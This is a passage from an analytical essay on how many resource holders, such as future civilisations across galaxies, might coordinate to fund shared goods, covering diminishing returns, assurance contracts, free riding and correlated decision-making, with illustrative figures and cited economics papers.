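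- **Many holders, coordinated.** Their own aims are just as far from satisfied, but each unit that one of them contributes now adds N units to the shared good. This multiplies the right-hand side by N as well. Dividing both sides by N leaves a factor of N^(−a) on the left.

Holders spend less on the shared good when the factor on the left is larger. They therefore spend the least when there are many of them and they don't coordinate, more when a single holder has all the resources, and the most when there are many of them and they coordinate.

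The differences can be enormous. Suppose both sides use square roots (a = b = ½), k = 0.01 and there are a million holders. For a single holder, the ratio of shared to private spending is k², so 0.01% of resources go to the shared good. For a million uncoordinated holders, the ratio is k²/N, or one part in ten billion. For a million coordinated holders, it is k²N = 100, so the share is 99%. Out of 20 billion galaxies, the shared good would get 2 million from the single holder, 2 from the uncoordinated holders and 19.8 billion from the coordinated ones.

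### Where the ranking changes

The next table extends the comparison to other value functions. The entries are illustrative and assume k = 0.01, 20 billion galaxies in total, and a million holders in the cases with many holders.

| Own aims | Shared good | Galaxies given: many, uncoordinated | One holder | Many, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0 | 0 | all |
| Square root | Square root | 2 | 2 million | 19.8 billion |
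| Logarithm | Logarithm | 200 | 198 million | 198 million |
| Capped, 10x/(x + 9) | Capped, same form | 2,000 | 1.8 billion | 2 million |
| Linear | Logarithm | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Logarithm | Linear | 19.9 billion | all but 100 | all but 100 |

With logarithms on both sides, coordination brings the share back up to the single holder's k/(1 + k) but no higher. A coordinated holder faces the single holder's problem with two differences: it has a millionth of the resources, and each unit it gives adds a million units to the shared good. As with a single giver, neither difference affects the share under logarithms. The second difference raises the share under square roots and lowers it under the capped function.

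Forethought lists ln(1 + x) among the functions for which coordinated holders give more than a single holder. With that function on both sides, coordinated holders in this example give about 9,900 more galaxies than the 198 million a single holder gives.

In the capped case, coordinated holders give only about a thousandth as much as a single holder would, because they agree to stop when giving more would do almost no good. The recipient loses little if its own welfare follows the same capped function, because 2 million galaxies already bring it within 0.001% of its limit.

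A different kind of cap produces Forethought's own exception. Suppose each holder's private aims gain nothing after one unit of resources, and its concern for the shared good is linear with a weight k below 1. A single holder of all B units keeps one and gives away B − 1. If the B units are split among N holders, each unit given is worth N·k to the giver, even with coordination. If N·k is below 1, each holder keeps one unit before giving anything, so together they give B − N.

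If there are 20 billion galaxies and each holder needs one, a million holders would give away almost the same share as a single holder. If each needed 15,000 galaxies, the million holders would give away 25% of the total, while a single holder would give away nearly all of it. This result holds only if concern for the recipients is very weak, with k below one millionth. At k = 0.01, a million coordinated holders would give away everything, because they would value the multiplied gift more than meeting their own needs.

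If coordination is impossible, a poor civilisation may get more help from one enormous neighbour than from a million smaller ones with the same total wealth. The help would then depend on that one neighbour's values, whereas a large group is more likely to include a civilisation that cares about the poor one's welfare.

### A hundred trillion dollars

The earlier example of a person with 100 trillion dollars shows how coordination works when the largest values are linear. Acting alone, she spent nothing on the shared good, because a dollar spent on it was worth only 5 × 10⁻¹² to her, compared with 0.025 for a dollar spent on simulations of herself.

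Forethought then divides the same money equally among ten billion people, giving each $10,000. Without coordination, each person spends $400 on comforts and $9,600 on simulations. In total, $4 trillion goes to comforts, $96 trillion to simulations and nothing to the shared good. If they coordinate, each dollar one person contributes adds ten billion dollars to the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to her. That is twice the value of a dollar of simulations, so she buys none. She also cuts her spending on comforts to $100, because further dollars there would add less than 0.05 each. In total, comforts now get $1 trillion and the shared good gets $99 trillion.

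The result depends on having enough people. Each person values a dollar of simulations five billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good, so with fewer than five billion people, coordination would change nothing. Forethought is very uncertain about the real ratio, but thinks a few thousand or a few million is quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible.

Few civilisations may be close enough to one another to coordinate on that scale. In Finnveden's simulation, humanity gets on average 5% of the space it could reach, which would suggest around 20 civilisations in such a region if all were about the same size. With 20 holders, k = 0.01 and linear values, coordination leads to no giving, because if every holder gives one unit, each values the total given at only 0.2 of a unit kept. With square-root values, coordination raises the share given to about 0.2%, compared with 99%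 for a million holders.

### Why contracts may not stop free riding

People pay for most shared goods through taxes, which work because governments can force everyone to contribute. Forethought considers taxation the best available method for a future society, although taxation also forces people to pay for goods they don't value. Civilisations in different galaxies would probably have to rely on voluntary agreements, since a threat to punish one that didn't contribute might take a billion years to reach it.

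An assurance contract is a voluntary agreement that binds its signatories only if enough parties sign. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody can free ride, because a single refusal cancels the deal. But one mistake or one misjudged partner also cancels it. If each party independently had a 1% chance of refusing, 20 civilisations would all sign 82% of the time, but a million would almost never all sign.

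Requiring only 90% to sign makes the contract less fragile, but each party can then hope that enough others will sign without it. Forethought works through an example in which 1,000 people each value a dollar of the shared good at 1% of a dollar spent privately. The contract asks each signatory for $1 and takes effect if at least 900 sign. Each person would then get $9 of value, by their own standards, for $1. Everyone signing is not an equilibrium, because any one person could drop out without stopping the contract from taking effect. If everyone signs with the same probability, that probability is about 89.5% in equilibrium, and the contract takes effect only about a third of the time.

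Larger gains make the contract more likely to succeed, but they have to be very large. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.1% of private spending, the probability of success is 99%. If they value it at only 0.001%, the probability falls to 0.001%, even though success would still bring each signatory $900 of value for $1. Paying signatories a little if the contract fails makes signing slightly more attractive, but people can still hold out in the hope that it will succeed without them.

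More elaborate schemes have a similar weakness. *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* (Saijo and Yamato, 2009) studies voluntary schemes for providing a good that outsiders can't be stopped from enjoying. In one example, two agents with logarithmic values have 10 and 20 units. If both join a standard scheme, the first contributes 5 and the second 6, so they get 11 units of the shared good. But if the second joins, the first prefers to stay out, because it keeps all 10 of its units and still enjoys the 6 that the second provides. The second also prefers to stay out if the first joins.

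Saijo and Yamato prove that no scheme meeting certain mild conditions can give everyone a reason to join across a wide enough range of such cases. For the standard schemes, the cases in which everyone wants to join become rarer as the group grows, and eventually vanish. They also describe an exception, in which a designer cancels the good unless everyone joins and can stop the others from producing it themselves. Such a designer would have to be able and willing to stop a rich civilisation from helping its poor neighbour. The proofs assume that everyone knows everyone's preferences. Forethought notes that they cover only some kinds of one-shot scheme, and leaves open whether a repeated scheme, in which people can see who contributed before, might work.

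Bargaining doesn't avoid the problem either, since parties can refuse to take part. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, find that even where an efficient outcome is possible, very small transaction costs can prevent it, and they outline a form of coercion that would restore it. Hong and Lim (2016) ran this game as an experiment and found that the results fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted, especially in larger groups. People may be more willing to take part than purely calculating agents. It is unclear whether a civilisation would behave more like the people in the experiment or the agents in the theory.

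### The incentive to stop caring

A civilisation could also free ride by changing its own values. If it expects someone to offer a deal to everyone who cares about poor civilisations, it can remove that concern from its values beforehand. It would then predictably refuse to contribute, so whoever designs the deal leaves it out. The others help the poor civilisations without it, which is a good outcome by its original values.

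In the example of ten civilisations with 100 galaxies each, one that removed its concern for the neighbour would keep all 100 galaxies, and the other nine would still give the neighbour a total of about 81. By its original values, this is better than keeping 91 while the neighbour gets 90. But all ten have the same incentive, and if they all act on it, nobody offers the neighbour anything, which is worse than if there had been no prospect of a deal.

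Voters on Earth can face a similar temptation. *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting* (Buchholz, Haupt and Peters, 2005) models citizens who elect the governments that will negotiate a pollution treaty. These citizens have a reason to choose politicians less green than themselves. In the extreme case where pollution is fully global, the elected politicians pay no attention to the environment, and the treaty achieves nothing. Without negotiations, voters can elect greener politicians, and the damage can be lower.

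The designer of a deal could respond by committing in advance to include everyone who ever cared, whatever they value now. A civilisation that stopped caring would then only make the deal fail. Forethought points out that this requires a way to verify everyone's past values, and that it gives civilisations a reason to change their values before the designer commits, since they could still escape the deal that way. Civilisations billions of light years apart would find it especially hard to know who had acted first.

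### Correlated decisions instead of contracts

ECL, described earlier, could make a contract unnecessary, because a civilisation that reasons this way can't expect similar civilisations to give away their galaxies if it keeps its own.

Forethought expresses the benefit of switching from a private aim to a common one as a ratio:

correlated agents who share the common aim / correlated agents who share the private aim

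Suppose a trillion agents with correlated decisions value flourishing lives anywhere, and a million of them also want more of the same private good. If one of that million spends a unit on the private good, that is evidence that the group will spend a million units on it. If the agent spends the unit on flourishing lives instead, that is evidence that a trillion units will go to them, a million times as many. Switching to flourishing lives is therefore worthwhile unless the agent values its private aim at least a million times as much as the common one. A fuller calculation weights each agent by how strongly its decision correlates with one's own.

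The ratio is largest when the private aim concerns only the agent itself, as with its own comfort, because nobody else shares that aim. Forethought suggests that the ratio might then exceed 10³⁰ in a large enough multiverse. But many private aims concern more than the agent itself, and others may share them. For example, a civilisation that wants its art to exist everywhere may find that those who decide as it does want the same art.

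The essay's authors disagree about how closely decision procedures and private values are linked, and so about the size of the ratio. If nearly every correlated agent shares both aims, the ratio is close to 1 and correlation adds nothing. Finnveden's ratio b/a, also a guess, measures much the same thing.

Unlike coordination by contract, coordination through correlation doesn't require power to be widely distributed. A single ruler of all 20 billion galaxies has nobody within reach to make a deal with, but may still have correlated counterparts elsewhere. But the exceptions for steep diminishing returns still apply. Correlation, like a contract, means that each unit the ruler gives produces more of the common good. A ruler with logarithmic functions on both sides therefore gives the same share as before, k/(1 + k), and one with capped functions gives less.

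An agent that cares about a particular poor neighbour can count only the correlated civilisations near enough to help that neighbour, which excludes any that are permanently out of reach. If nine others could help, and the correlation gives each a 10% chance of matching the agent's decision, then for each galaxy the agent gives, it can expect the others to give 0.9 more in total, compared with nine more under a contract.

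### What the givers would agree to fund

This assumes that the civilisations share some aim. They would have nothing to fund together if their values had nothing in common, though they also wouldn't need a deal if their values were identical. Forethought expects people's values to end up somewhere in between, but people on Earth share a biology and a long history, and aliens may share neither.

Any group with a common aim can cooperate on its own, so universal agreement isn't necessary. With a million holders, k = 0.01 and linear values, a group of slightly more than 100 would be enough. If there were only 20 holders, they would be too few even if they all agreed.

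However, agents won't always put their resources into the most widely shared aim. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a unit spent on her nation at 0.01 and a unit spent on a good that everyone shares at 0.0001. She can coordinate with a billion fellow nationalists on the first or with ten billion people on the second. With that coordination, each unit she spends is worth ten million to her if it goes to the nation and one million if it goes to the universal good, so she joins the nationalists. Likewise, if a tenth of rich civilisations valued the moon-carvers' monuments a hundred times as much as anyone's welfare, those civilisations would pool their galaxies to carve moons instead of improving welfare.

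Forethought is somewhat optimistic if there are objective moral truths, since many different agents might then place at least a little value on the best use of resources. It also expects coordination among very different minds to favour more universal goods than coordination among humans alone would. Humans might spend resources on happy human-like societies even if other minds could flourish more with the same resources. But civilisations capable of ECL might mainly share values that helped them get that far, such as survival, growth and knowledge. They could agree to build libraries and fortresses across a region without helping a poor civilisation there.

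When values are linear and the group is large, what the civilisations all value therefore matters more than how strongly they value it. A group that values a shared good at 1% of its private aims would spend everything on it, and so would a group that values it at 50%. If the value of both the private aims and the shared good is logarithmic in resources, the strength of concern still determines the share of resources spent on the good, but the good can have just as little to do with anyone's welfare.

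Some shared aims could leave recipients worse off. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers and vast nature preserves in space. It doesn't expect such projects to dominate, since most people's values aren't directly opposed. But if a thousand rich civilisations each slightly valued untouched galaxies, they could agree to leave a region empty and stop anyone from settling it, including a civilisation that had just evolved there.
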